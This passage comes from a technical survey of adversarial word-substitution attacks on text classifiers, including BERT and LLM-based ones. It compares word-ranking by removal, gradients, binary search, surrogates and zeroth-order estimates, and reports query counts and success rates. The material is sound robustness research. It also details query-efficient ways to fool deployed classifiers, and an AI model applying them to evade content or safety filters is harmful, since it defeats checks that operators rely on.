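Without constraints, almost every attack succeeds, so the success rate can't show which ranking is better either. Ranking helps by reducing the number of words changed. On a 20-word review, 16.6% is about 3.3 words and 20.2% is about 4. An attack that took words in random order and chose substitutes at random still succeeded on 98.7% of the MR reviews when it could keep sampling and change the same word again, but it changed 37.5% of the words.

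Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's tasks are too easy and its constraints too strict for meaningful research on search methods. That objection is fair for the counter-fitted results but applies less to HowNet, where the attack had enough substitutes for the order in which it replaced words to matter, and a similarity limit could still stop it. On Yelp with BERT, ranking words by removal instead of randomly changed the success rate by 20 points.

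### DeepWordBug against a gradient baseline

Gao and colleagues compared their removal scores with gradients in 2018. They used the same misspellings for every ranking and gave each attack a budget of 30 single-character edits. Their white-box baseline ranked tokens by the size of the gradient. Across eight datasets, the attacks reduced accuracy by these average amounts, as percentages of the original accuracy:

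| Score | Word-level LSTM | Character-level CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| Gradient size | 21.0% | 22.1% |
| Replace-1 | 63.0% | 48.6% |
| Head | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| Tail | 68.1% | 31.8% |
| Combined | 64.4% | 30.4% |

The 21.0% average corrects an apparent misprint in the paper. The gradient attack cut the LSTM's accuracy on one news dataset from 90.5% to 48.5%, a relative drop of about 46%, but the paper lists the drop as 10.13% and so gives an average of 16.46%. Even with the correction, Replace-1 reduced the LSTM's accuracy about three times as much as the gradient attack did, and it was more effective in 15 of the 16 combinations of dataset and model. The exception was the character-level model on a set of emails.

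Gao and colleagues think the likely reason is that gradients are a poor measure of a token's importance. But the test on the word-level model strongly favours Replace-1, which measures the exact effect of a misspelling there, while the gradient norm indicates only general sensitivity. Replace-1 would have lost this advantage if the attack had used synonyms. The gap was smaller but still large on the character-level model, where a changed letter is usually still a known symbol.

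The random baseline also looks odd. The news texts average about 41 words, and each edit to the LSTM's input misspells a different word, so thirty edits would turn about three-quarters of a typical text into unknown-word tokens. Yet random choice lowered accuracy only from 90.5% to 89.3%, while Replace-1 lowered it to 36.1%. Such different results are hard to believe, because any two selections of 30 words from a 41-word text share at least 19 words. The random attack may have made fewer changes than its budget allowed. The gap between random choice and the other scores is therefore less reliable than it looks, and the gradient baseline may call for some caution too.

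### Do the two scores find the same words?

Liang and colleagues compared the words found by gradients with those found by removal, rather than comparing attack success. They compared each class's most frequent hot phrases, which came from gradients, with a list containing, from each training text, the word whose removal changed the output most.

On a set of product reviews, the top-ten lists produced by gradients and by removal shared seven words for positive reviews, including "great", "easy" and "excellent", and eight for negative reviews, including "not", "problem" and "slow". About 80% of the phrases on the lists were the same. Only gradients found "disappointed" and "terrible" in the product reviews, and only removal found "beautiful" and "charming" in a set of film reviews. Liang and colleagues used all four words in successful attacks and conclude that the methods complement each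 other.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a word gets onto a list by being influential in many texts. The lists could agree well even if the two scores often ranked the words of a single review differently. Liang and colleagues report that the two methods often found the same phrases in individual texts, but they give no figure. The product-review classifier also had only one convolutional layer, and the two scores should agree more in a shallow network than in a deep one like BERT.

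The timings don't show the expected speedup from gradients. Building the lists for 560,000 encyclopedia entries took 116 hours with gradients and 107 hours with removal. The entries average about 54 words, so removal needed roughly 54 forward passes for each backward pass. The gradient method should have finished far sooner if the backward pass had taken up most of its time. Most of the 116 hours probably went to other work, or the gradient code was slow.

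### Combining removal with attention

Some attacks combine word removal with attention weights, which determine how much a network draws on each token when it processes the others. In *Deceiving Question-Answering Models*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2024) attack models that answer questions about a passage. They average the attention weights from a language model trained for question answering over its layers to get one score per word. They get a second score by deleting each word in turn and measuring the change in the log probability of the answer. They then put the two sets of scores on the same scale, add them, and attack the words with the highest totals.

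With the number of substitutes held constant, the combined ranking did more damage than either attention or removal alone at every number of targeted words tested. This held both for questions answered with a phrase from the passage and for yes-or-no questions, which are close to ordinary classification. The result suggests that attention carries some information that removal misses. The combination doesn't save any queries, because it still removes every word once. The test doesn't include a gradient ranking, so we can't tell whether adding gradients to removal would work as well.

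*A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* scores words by attention instead of by removing them. The attention scores come from a separate trained model, which scores every word in one pass without querying the victim classifier.

### Newer classifiers

Most of the evidence so far comes from BERT, which dates from 2018, and from older recurrent and convolutional networks. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare gradient and removal rankings on newer classifiers while keeping the rest of the attack fixed. Several recent papers address closely related questions.

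*Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) attacked Polish classifiers, including a Polish version of BERT, with words ranked in several ways. One ranking used SHAP, which resembles word removal but hides many combinations of words and averages each word's effect. Attacks on ranked words did better than attacks on random ones. In seven comparisons, SHAP's success rate was equal to or higher than the plain gradient's, with the largest gap at 22% against 12%. This is the closest recent evidence, and it agrees with the HowNet results, but SHAP scores can be quite different from those found by deleting one word at a time, for example because SHAP can detect redundant words that single deletions miss.

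*XAI-Units* (2025) tested five methods of scoring words on two fine-tuned language models. The two best methods on both models were removing features one at a time and a sampling method that took at least ten times as long. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight path from a reference input, may be less suitable for text because the points between two tokens don't correspond to any real input. The aim was to explain the models' outputs, so the results don't show which ranking would help an attacker most.

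Other recent results do not isolate the effect of word ranking, although they are easier to mistake for tests of it. *WADBERT* (2026) ran five attacks on a classifier of web requests, and the one that ranked words by gradient had the highest success rate on both datasets. *WADBERT* offers the ranking as a possible explanation, but the attacks also chose their substitutes differently. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compared gradient-guided swaps with random swaps at the same randomly chosen positions, which is a fair test of how to choose a substitute but not of how to choose the word to replace.

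Some newer work doesn't rank the words. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) attacks language models used to classify sentiment and topic. By default, the attack picks up to five words at random and uses its queries to find good substitutes for them.

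## Reducing the number of queries that removal needs

Scoring the words of a 215-word review by removal takes 216 queries, and the attacker can't rank the words until it has all the results. If the attack succeeds after changing five words, 210 of those queries went to words it never changed. To use fewer queries, the attacker can look for the top few words without scoring the rest, or reuse results from earlier queries on other texts.

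### Searching by halves

Ghosh and Rusert (2024), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, adapt binary search to the problem. The attacker deletes the first half of the text and queries the classifier, then puts it back and deletes the second half. The half whose removal lowers the confidence score more becomes the search area. The attacker splits it in two, deletes each part from the full text in turn, and repeats this until the search area is a single word. (The paper's pseudocode queries the half in the search area instead of the text without it, which would send the search into the wrong half. The paper's description and diagrams agree with the steps given here.)

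Eight splits are enough to get from 215 words to one, and each split takes two queries, so finding the first word takes about 16 queries, plus one for the original text. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, with a classifier based on ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, the average was 17.2 queries, compared with 230.6 for removing each word in turn.

The attacker stores the score of every segment in a tree. To find the next word, they continue from the unexplored segment whose removal lowered the confidence score most. Finding two words in an IMDB review took an average of 25.0 queries, and finding ten took 57.0. In AG News, a set of short news items on four topics, finding ten words took 35.9 queries, only slightly fewer than the 39.5 needed to score every word.

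The method saves queries only if the attacker stops before ranking every word. Ranking all $n$ words takes $n-1$ splits with two queries each, or $2n-1$ queries including the one for the original text. For a 215-word review, that is 429 queries, about twice as many as word-by-word removal.

### Words that hide one another

Suppose a text has four words, and removing them one at a time lowers the label's logit by 3, −2.5, 1 and 0.5. The second word counts against the label, so removing it raises the logit. If these effects add up, removing the first half lowers the logit by 0.5 and removing the second half lowers it by 1.5. The search moves into the second half and returns the word with an effect of 1. The word with an effect of 3 comes second or third, depending on how the attacker breaks a tie, because the second word cancels most of its effect when the two are removed together.

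Halving can also find words that single removals miss. In the earlier example with "superb", "brilliant" and "enjoyable", removing either of the first two words barely changed the confidence score, but removing both changed the label. If both are in the same half of the review, removing that half shows their joint effect, and the search then returns one of them first. If they are in different halves, removing either half leaves one of the two words in place, which still masks the effect of removing the other.

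The classifier must also score texts with half their words missing. These texts differ from its training data much more than a review with one word deleted does, so the scores that guide the first few splits may be the least reliable.

Ghosh and Rusert checked how often halving agreed with word-by-word removal. Halving's top ten words left out the word that removal ranked first in 255 of 1,000 news items and in 583 of 1,000 IMDB reviews, which are longer. Ten words picked at random left it out in 647 and 921, respectively. Halving therefore did much better than chance, but it still missed removal's top word in most of the reviews.

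### Fewer queries or fewer changes

To see how much this matters, Ghosh and Rusert ran the same attack with both methods of selecting words. The attack replaced each selected word with its most damaging WordNet synonym, and they varied the number of words it could change. These are the results for BERT, with success rates calculated from the accuracy before and after each attack:

| Dataset | Word limit | Success, removal | Success, halving | Queries, removal | Queries, halving |
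|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 5 | 21.9% | 10.8% | 265 | 82 |
| IMDB | 15 | 44.4% | 28.5% | 317 | 173 |
| IMDB | None | 96.1% | 95.1% | 578 | 746 |
| Yelp | 5 | 23.4% | 19.5% | 171 | 74 |
| Yelp | 15 | 52.6% | 47.1% | 222 | 150 |
| Yelp | None | 95.4% | 94.8% | 372 | 415 |
| AG News | 5 | 14.0% | 11.5% | 69 | 56 |
| AG News | 15 | 37.1% | 35.3% | 125 | 127 |
| AG News | None | 76.8% | 75.7% | 196 | 214 |

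With a limit of five words, halving cut the queries on IMDB by more than two-thirds but also cut the success rate by half. Without a limit, almost every attack on the reviews succeeded, and halving used more queries than removal. Against an LSTM on IMDB, halving used 756 queries and removal used 353. Even a complete tree would add only about 230 queries for an average review, so the attack must also have tried many more synonyms before it reached the right words.

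An attacker can make up for a worse ranking by changing more words. On IMDB, halving with a limit of 30 words succeeded on 45.1% of reviews and used 268 queries on average. Removal reached a similar success rate with a limit of 15 words, but it used 317 queries. Halving therefore suits an attacker who cares more about using fewer queries than about changing less of the text.

Halving looks better for attacks on single characters. Against a character-level model of film-review sentences, halving with a limit of 15 characters succeeded on 55% of texts with 50 queries, while removal with a limit of five succeeded on 44% with 108. The influential characters may cluster in the same few words, which would make them easier to find by testing segments.

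Ghosh and Rusert also estimated what an attacker could gain by choosing the better method for each text. Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, removal averaged 407 queries on IMDB without a word limit, and halving averaged 526. Using halving only on reviews that needed 30 or fewer changes reduced the average to 341. But an attacker doesn't know beforehand how many changes a review will need. When they tried to predict this from the classifier's initial confidence, the average was at least 419, worse than using removal every time.

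### Larger splits and a switch to single words

*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* generalizes halving by splitting each segment into $N$ parts. Finding one word among $n$ then takes about $N \log_N n$ queries. For 215 words this is 15.5 with two parts, 14.7 with three and 18.0 with six, so three is the best choice by a small margin. In attacks on DistilBERT with IMDB reviews, splitting into two, three and six parts took averages of 484, 461 and 569 queries, all more than the 425 that removal took.

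Hybrid Select stops splitting once a segment is shorter than a threshold, usually 10% of the text, and then removes the segment's words one at a time. With three-way splits, a 215-word review shrinks to a segment of about eight words after nine queries, and scoring those words takes eight more. The total of 17 is close to the 16 that halving needs, but the attacker gets a separate score for each of the eight words, so one word's effect can't mask another's, though effects can still cancel out in the larger segments.

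Another version makes its first split at sentence boundaries and removes each sentence from the full text, whereas TextBugger submits each sentence alone. Dynamic Select chooses $N$ by text length, using the value that needed the fewest queries on a separate set of texts. To find these values, the attacker must first attack those texts several times. Without the switch to single words, Dynamic Select used more queries than removal against five of the six models on IMDB.

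The experiments covered two BERT-like encoders, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, and four larger language models used as classifiers. This table shows the average queries per successful attack, first for removal and then for Hybrid Select with three-way splits. The attacks could change any number of words.

| Model | IMDB (215 words) | Yelp (157) | AG News (43) | Rotten Tomatoes (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
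| DistilBERT | 425 → 392 | 329 → 346 | 153 → 138 | 50 → 38 |
| DeBERTa | 303 → 302 | 462 → 497 | 154 → 138 | 60 → 49 |
| GPT-2 | 593 → 475 | 355 → 367 | 156 → 146 | 49 → 38 |
| GPT-Neo | 462 → 457 | 323 → 289 | 153 → 134 | 48 → 36 |
| T5 | 412 → 392 | 525 → 543 | 171 → 159 | 58 → 48 |
| Llama 3 | 430 → 427 | not tested | 155 → 152 | not tested |

Hybrid Select's success rate was within two points of removal's in 20 of these 22 comparisons. The exceptions were GPT-2 on IMDB, where it rose from 90% to 98%, and T5 on Yelp, where it fell from 74% to 69%. The sentence version did better on some long reviews, cutting DistilBERT's average on IMDB to 362 queries, but used more queries than removal against every model on AG News. The paper's headline saving of about 26% is that 362 measured against halving's 484, and the saving over removal is 15%.

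The savings on the shortest texts are hard to explain. In a 20-word review, Hybrid Select switches to single words only when a segment is down to two words, so it should need nearly as many queries as plain three-way splitting. Yet it used 12 to 14 fewer against all five models. Perhaps the two programs count queries differently.

The success rates also depend on the attack being able to change words without limit, because any order then reaches the useful words eventually. With a limit of 15 words on IMDB, removal succeeded against DistilBERT on 56% of reviews with 279 queries, and Hybrid Select succeeded on 39% with 124. On Yelp, removal succeeded on 52% and Hybrid Select on 39%. Hybrid Select loses about as much as halving does when the attack can change only a few words.

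### Reusing scores across texts

If the word "dull" appears in a hundred reviews, removal pays to score it in each of them. Chen and Liu (2021), in *CRank*, score it once and reuse the result. Instead of masking the target word, they mask everything else. Their preferred version puts three mask words on either side of the target and takes the classifier's confidence in the label as the score:

$$C(w) = F_y(\text{mask}, \text{mask}, \text{mask}, w, \text{mask}, \text{mask}, \text{mask}).$$

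The number of masks is the same for reviews of any length, so the score depends only on the word and the label. Chen and Liu also tried submitting the word alone, as an attack called WordsWorth does to score words. On average, this version succeeded on 62.9% of texts, compared with 65.9% with masks on both sides.

The attacker first has to score the vocabulary. Scoring 20,000 different words takes 20,000 queries, which is 20 per text for 1,000 texts but 200 per text for 100. For 215-word reviews, this method uses fewer queries than removal only if the attacker targets more than 90 reviews.

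Chen and Liu tested the scores on a convolutional network and an LSTM, using small character edits that turn a word into one the model doesn't know. Averaged over all the tests, CRank used 25 queries per successful attack and removal used 102, while the success rate fell by only one point. The average hides large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | Words per text | Success, removal | Success, CRank | Queries, removal | Queries, CRank |
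|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 17 | 75.9% | 75.6% | 23 | 12 |
| AG News | 38 | 51.5% | 59.4% | 50 | 21 |
| IMDB | 266 | 73.2% | 62.8% | 233 | 43 |

On IMDB, CRank lost more than ten points. A score that ignores context can't reflect a word's effect in a particular review. In "the film is not good", "good" gets a low score for the negative label because it looks like praise, although removing it lowered the confidence score by 0.30 in the earlier example. A word that appears twice gets the same score both times, even if one use is sincere and the other sarcastic.

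Ignoring context can also help, because one redundant word can't mask the effect of another when the classifier scores them separately. In the example with "superb", "brilliant" and "enjoyable", the classifier gives "superb" and "brilliant" each a positive score of 0.729 alone, and "enjoyable" 0.450. Scoring the words separately therefore ranks the two decisive words first, whereas removal ranked them last.

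This may be why CRank did better than removal on AG News, since a sports story usually contains several words that suggest sport. It would also explain why the success rate on AG News rose from 51.5% to 69.4% when Chen and Liu recalculated the removal scores after every change, since this too reveals redundant words. Recalculating more than tripled the number of queries, to 165.

### Learning from the attack's own queries

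Chen and Liu also tried raising a word's stored score slightly when it contributed to a successful attack and lowering it when it didn't, but this barely changed the results. Li and Yang use the same information more fully. As the attack works through a set of texts, they refit their logistic regression on the earlier queries, with the words of each altered text as the input and the outcome as the target.

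Li and Yang's explanation suggests ranking words by their association with success, but their pseudocode gives the value 1 to queries that leave the label unchanged, which would reverse the order. A successful text no longer contains the words that the attack replaced, so if changing "wonderful" to "wondrous" flipped the label, the regression would associate "wondrous" with success and "wonderful" with failure. The pseudocode would therefore put "wonderful" first, which seems the more sensible order for choosing words to replace.

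The attacker pays little in advance, because the training data are queries that the attack sends anyway. Li and Yang put the new ranking into TextFooler and attacked BERT with 1,000 IMDB reviews:

| Version of the attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| With the learned ranking | 12.1% | 8.7% | 430 |
| With the learned ranking and fewer synonyms to try | 13.4% | 6.1% | 404 |

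The learned ranking saved 704 queries per review without lowering the success rate, but the attack changed about 19 words in an average review instead of 13. Skipping removal accounts for only about 215 of the saved queries. The rest must come from trying fewer substitutes, perhaps because the regression had learned to avoid words that have no useful substitutes.

The last version also predicts which synonyms will work. If a swap lowers the confidence score, the attack measures the direction from the old word to the new one in embedding space. For the next word, it tries only synonyms that lie in a similar direction. With both shortcuts, the average number of queries fell from 827 to 471 on Yelp and from 357 to 188 on AG News, again without lowering the success rate. But the share of words changed on AG News rose from 22.0% to 26.6%. Li and Yang give separate figures for the ranking only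 on IMDB, but report consistent results on the other datasets.

### Training a model to pick the words

An attacker with many texts can train a neural network to select words. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) compares this approach with one based on removal. The removal-based method, Greedy Attack, masks each word in turn, picks the $k$ most influential words, and tries every word from a fixed list in each of those positions. With the paper's list of 500 common words, changing two words in a 326-word review takes about 1,326 queries.

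Gumbel Attack replaces both steps with trained networks. One gives each word a probability of being selected for change, and the other picks the replacements. Once trained, they can alter a text without querying the victim model.

Picking a word is an all-or-nothing choice with no useful derivative, so the selector can't learn from it directly. Yang and colleagues therefore use the Gumbel trick, which adds random noise to the logarithms of the probabilities and passes the results through a softmax. This gives weights between 0 and 1, with most of the weight on one word. During training, they blend each word's embedding with that of a blank token according to the word's weight, and the selector learns to choose words whose blanking changes the label.

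This training uses the victim's gradients. A black-box attacker can instead train the selector to imitate removal scores, which requires running removal on every training text. Yang and colleagues trained the selector with gradients in all their experiments, so their results don't measure how well the black-box version works.

Gumbel Attack was the fastest method timed, even with its training time spread over the texts attacked. It also reduced the attack's success more than any other shortcut discussed here. With two words changed in each IMDB review, Greedy Attack reduced a convolutional network's accuracy by 75%, and Gumbel Attack reduced it by 25%. Some of that gap may come from the network that picks the replacement words. These didn't have to be synonyms. For example, one altered review contains "4 crafted film" where the original had "wonderfully crafted film".

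A selector can learn from a model other than the victim. Explain2Attack learns which words matter from a substitute model trained on a similar domain. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* likewise takes its attention scores from a separate network. Ranking words with such a model avoids one query to the victim per word, but that model may rely on different words than the victim does.

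## Obtaining gradients when the model is hidden

An attacker who can't see inside the victim model can still compute gradients on a surrogate model, which helps if the surrogate relies on much the same words as the victim. The attacker can also try to estimate the victim's gradients from its confidence scores. Several attacks that start from one of these ideas still rank words by the effect of removing them.

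### Ranking words on a surrogate

The attacker can use a surrogate just to rank the words, then test substitutes on the victim as usual. If the ranking is bad, the attack needs more queries and changes more words, but the attacker can still see from the victim's outputs which substitutes work.

*Explain2Attack* transfers a ranking in this way. The attacker trains two networks on data similar to the victim's, such as Yelp reviews when the victim classifies film reviews. One network, the selector, picks a few words from each review, and the other has to predict the label from those words alone. The selector therefore learns which words carry the label, and its scores replace the removal scores in TextFooler. These are the averages per text with each ranking:

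| Victim and dataset | Queries, removal | Queries, selector | Words changed, removal | Words changed, selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 980.5 | 873.5 | 18.7 | 22.0 |
| CNN, IMDB | 444.0 | 404.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| LSTM, IMDB | 500.2 | 440.5 | 7.6 | 11.3 |
| BERT, MR | 181.6 | 184.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

The victim's accuracy after the attack differed by less than 0.6 points between the two rankings in all four cases. On IMDB, skipping removal should save about 215 queries per review, but the total fell by only 40 to 107. The attack must have used the rest to try substitutes for less useful words, which fits the larger number of words changed. *Explain2Attack* presents its fewer queries per changed word as an advantage, but that ratio also falls when an attack changes more words than necessary. The paper also reports results only for the best substitute dataset for each victim, which an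 attacker would have to identify.

In *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks using Target Information*, Hossam, Le and colleagues (2021) trained the selector to match the victim's confidence scores instead of the labels in the substitute data. This reduced the average number of queries in three of four tests, for example from 402.5 to 345.6 for the CNN on IMDB, but raised it from 440.2 to 652.7 for the LSTM on IMDB.

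These averages exclude the queries that supplied the training scores. In a second version, Hossam and colleagues used the victim's scores for 5,000 texts from its test set, which saved about 20 queries per attacked review for the CNN on IMDB. At that rate, the attacker would have to attack about 250 reviews to save as many queries as the training used. In two of the four tests, this version saved no queries.

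The logistic regression that Li and Yang fit to earlier queries is in effect a very small surrogate. Its coefficients are the gradient of its logit with respect to the presence of each word.

An attacker with a surrogate model can test word deletions on it without querying the victim. The attacker therefore has little reason to prefer the gradient norm, which was usually no better than deletion in the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues.

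### Submitting finished texts

The attacker can also build the whole adversarial text on the surrogate and submit only the result to the victim. Every substitution then has to work on the victim as well, and the attacker gets no feedback from the victim while building the text.

Li and colleagues tested this in 2018 with the three models from their white-box experiments. They generated texts against one model with TextBugger and submitted them to the others. These are the success rates on IMDB, with the model that the texts were built on in the first column:

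| Built on | Logistic regression | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 95.2% | 20.3% | 14.5% |
| CNN | 28.9% | 90.5% | 21.2% |
| LSTM | 28.8% | 23.8% | 86.6% |

On MR, only 18.3% to 31.1% of the texts fooled a second model, even though the models classified the same dataset and used the same pre-trained word embeddings, which should make transfer easier. One likely reason is that TextBugger stops as soon as the label changes, which may leave the text only just across the surrogate's decision boundary.

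Even one in four may be too high, because the paper doesn't say whether the transfer rates exclude texts that the second model misclassified before they were altered. Logistic regression misclassified 26.3% of the unaltered MR reviews, and the texts built on the other two models transferred to it at rates of 26.5% and 21.4%.

### What the two models need to share

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, measured transfer among 63 models. They first trained pairs of models that differed only in their random initialization, and used the transfer rate within each pair as a baseline. Then they changed one feature of the surrogate at a time and recorded how far the rate fell. With PWWS on AG News, these were the average falls:

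| What differed | Fall in transfer rate, in points |
|---|---|
| Tokenization (words, subwords or characters) | 28.6 |
| Architecture | 19.7 |
| Pre-trained embeddings | 8.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 |

A genetic algorithm gave the same order, but its largest fall on AG News was only 3 points. The choice of attack therefore strongly affects how closely the surrogate has to resemble the victim.

Adversarial texts also transfer better from BERT-type models to LSTMs, which they fooled 35.7% of the time, than from LSTMs to BERT-type models, which they fooled 19.0% of the time. Yuan and colleagues found that BERT-type models spread their attention over more words, which makes it harder to change their predictions by altering a few. This suggests that a small surrogate may be poor at ranking words for an attack on BERT, though the experiment tested finished texts, not rankings.

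All 63 models trained on the same data for each task, so the comparison can't show what happens when the training data differ. But another experiment in the same paper suggests that shared data matter a lot. It used a list of word replacements based only on how often each word occurred with each label in the training set. In MR, for example, "flaws" was associated with positive reviews and "flaw" with negative ones. Replacing words from this list, without querying any model, fooled the 63 models on an average of 79.0% of MR reviews and 39.6% of AG News items. A surrogate trained on the same reviews would probably learn many of the same accidental associations.

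The models also need to perform similar tasks. A topic classifier may rely on words like "election" or "striker", which are of little help in judging whether a review is positive.

The attacker may need little data of their own. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, the attacker gets the victim model's labels for 50 texts, converts the texts and labels to vectors with a public model, and groups them into clusters. A surrogate trained to predict the cluster then guides the choice of words to change. The highest success rate in ordinary classification was 82.68% across the models and datasets tested.

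### Using several surrogates

A text that fools several different models is more likely to exploit something they share. Yuan and colleagues found that attacks made with small ensembles transferred better than those made with single surrogates, with diminishing gains beyond six models.

They turned an ensemble of six models into replacement rules by averaging each allowed word swap's effect on the ensemble's logits over the training data, separately for each label. The attacker applies the rules with the largest average effects until 30% of the words have changed. The average effect therefore determines both which word to change and what to replace it with. On AG News, the rules succeeded on 69.0% of texts without any queries to the victim, averaged over the 63 models. PWWS succeeded on 69.1% with an average of 176 queries. On MR, the rules succeeded on 58.3% of texts against BERT-type models,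 compared with 78.5% for PWWS.

The rules came from six of those 63 models. But on the entailment dataset SNLI, the rules also worked against three models outside the pool, with success rates of 68% to 74%, about the same as TextFooler's.

*SEP-Attack*, published in 2026, adapts the changes to each text instead of using fixed rules. To attack BERT, it uses ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a CNN as surrogates. If surrogate $n$ has weight $w_n$ and gives class $k$ the confidence score $p_{n,k}$, the ensemble's margin for label $y$ is

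$$\delta(x) = \sum_n w_n \Big( p_{n,y}(x) - \max_{k \neq y} p_{n,k}(x) \Big).$$

The attacker doesn't know which surrogate most resembles the victim, so the attack tries four sets of weights, chosen to differ from one another. For each set, it goes through these steps ten times:

1. Delete each word in turn and rank the words by how low the margin falls.
2. Replace words in that order, choosing the synonym that lowers the margin most, until the distance from the original text reaches 0.20.
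3. Restore original words one at a time, each time choosing the word whose return leaves the margin lowest, until the distance is back within the limit of 0.15.

The last step compensates for errors in the ranking. If ranking by removal placed an unimportant word near the top, restoring that word barely weakens the attack, and a lower-ranked word can stay changed. The attack then selects ten of the resulting texts, submits them to the victim model, and succeeds if any of them changes the label.

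These are the success rates against BERT, with the best result from six query-based attacks in the last column:

| Dataset | SEP-Attack, 10 queries | Replacement rules, 10 queries | Best query-based attack, 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 70.2% | 38.0% | 63.1% |
| AG News | 58.8% | 22.4% | 40.5% |
| Yelp | 93.0% | 42.7% | 45.9% |
| IMDB | 99.1% | 25.9% | 45.4% |

The limit of 100 queries is too low for TextFooler to finish ranking the words in an average IMDB review. Its success rate on IMDB was 7.1%, compared with about 85% without a limit. The results are good evidence that SEP-Attack works with very few queries, but not that it ranks words better than the other attacks.

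Some of its changes are also hard to accept. In one IMDB example, it replaced "engaging" with "implicate" and "good" performances with "adequate" ones. The second change makes the review less favourable.

Going past the limit and then restoring words seems to matter more than the weighting. Raising the temporary limit from 0.175 to 0.20 increased success on AG News from 50.2% to 58.8%. Using random weights instead of deliberately varied ones reduced it by only 1.5 points, and leaving out the final selection reduced it by 0.4. (The paper gives a larger effect for both on Yelp, but it lists the full attack there at 99.1% in one table and 93.0% in another.)

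The same four surrogates also produced texts that fooled larger language models used as classifiers. Success rates on AG News were 38.7% for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 41.6% for Mistral with 7 billion. On Yelp they were 65.0% and 72.9%. All four figures are well below those for BERT, perhaps because the larger models have less in common with the surrogates.

### Estimating a gradient from confidence scores

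An attacker who sees confidence scores can estimate a derivative without a surrogate. For an image $x$, let $u_j$ be a vector with a 1 at pixel value $j$ and 0 everywhere else. The finite-difference estimate is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j} \approx \frac{F(x + \mu u_j) - F(x - \mu u_j)}{2\mu}.$$

The attacker makes the pixel slightly brighter, then slightly darker, and divides the difference between the two scores by the size of the step. The estimate becomes more accurate as $\mu$ shrinks, until rounding in the scores hides the difference. Such methods are called zeroth-order because they use the function's values but not its derivatives.

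In text, the attacker can't choose $\mu$, because the distance from the embedding $e_i$ to the embedding $e_k$ of the substitute token sets the size of the step. The closest equivalent is

$$D_{i \to k} = \frac{F(x) - F(x_{i \to k})}{\lVert e_k - e_i \rVert},$$

the average fall in the output per unit of distance. If $k$ is a blank token, the numerator is the removal score. Occlusion is therefore a finite difference with a long step, apart from the division by distance. If $k$ is a close synonym, $D_{i \to k}$ is nearer to the gradient's slope in that direction.

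The word "superb" in the earlier saturated example shows the range between the two:

| Replacement for "superb" | Step | Fall in the logit | Fall per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact gradient) | 0 | 0 | 0.059 |
| "magnificent" | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.081 |
| "decent" | 0.8 | 0.916 | 1.145 |
| Blank | 1 | 1.990 | 1.990 |

Depending on the replacement, the attacker measures something close to the gradient or something close to the effect of removal. Dividing a word's score by its distance from the replacement can also change the ranking. If two words have removal scores of 0.30 and 0.24 but lie 6 and 4 units from the blank token, their scores per unit are 0.05 and 0.06, so the second word now ranks higher. An attacker looking for influential words has little reason to divide, since they have to replace the whole word either way.

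### DiscreteZOO

Berger and colleagues built DiscreteZOO by adapting a zeroth-order image attack to text. The attacker doesn't know the victim model's embeddings, so DiscreteZOO measures distances in a public counter-fitted embedding space and assumes that a smooth transformation connects that space to the victim's.

The attack ranks the words by replacing each with the unknown-word token, which is ordinary occlusion. For each word in that order, it samples a set $N$ of neighbouring words and queries the victim with each one. If any of them changes the label, the attack stops. Otherwise it combines the results into a direction,

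$$v = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{k \in N} \frac{F(x) - F(x_{i \to k})}{\lVert e_k - e_i \rVert} \cdot \frac{e_k - e_i}{\lVert e_k - e_i \rVert}.$$

Each neighbour that lowered the confidence score shifts $v$ towards itself, and each one that raised the score shifts $v$ away. The attack moves the word's embedding along $v$, finds the nearest real word, and keeps that word unless it makes the attack's objective worse. DiscreteZOO therefore uses its estimated gradient only to choose substitutes, not to rank words.

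Berger and colleagues compared it with ranked greedy search, which uses the same ranking but tries every allowed substitute. The strict rules require word similarity and BERTScore to both be at least 0.9, and the looser rules require both to be at least 0.7.

| Dataset and rules | Success, greedy | Success, DiscreteZOO | Queries, greedy | Queries, DiscreteZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, strict | 17.8% | 20.4% | 30.1 | 33.2 |
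| MR, looser | 78.2% | 60.5% | 67.3 | 66.0 |
| MR, none | 99.6% | 97.9% | 153.8 | 118.7 |
| SNLI, strict | 19.6% | 21.2% | 26.2 | 26.9 |
| SNLI, looser | 88.1% | 81.7% | 39.8 | 37.1 |
| SNLI, none | 100.0% | 98.1% | 84.9 | 58.3 |

DiscreteZOO's small lead under the strict rules probably has little to do with gradients. It samples up to ten neighbours per word, and most words have fewer than ten allowed substitutes, so it usually tries them all before using a gradient direction. Berger and colleagues expect the two attacks to give similar results in that case.

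The looser rules are a better test because they allow more substitutes. Under them, DiscreteZOO's success rate on MR was almost 18 points lower for about the same number of queries, and even greedy search in random order did better than DiscreteZOO.

With no rules, DiscreteZOO used 23% fewer queries on MR and 31% fewer on SNLI, but its success rate was about two points lower. Berger and colleagues interpret this as a slight benefit from approximate gradients in large search spaces. But DiscreteZOO also stops at the first sampled word that changes the label, which could explain some or all of the reduction in queries.

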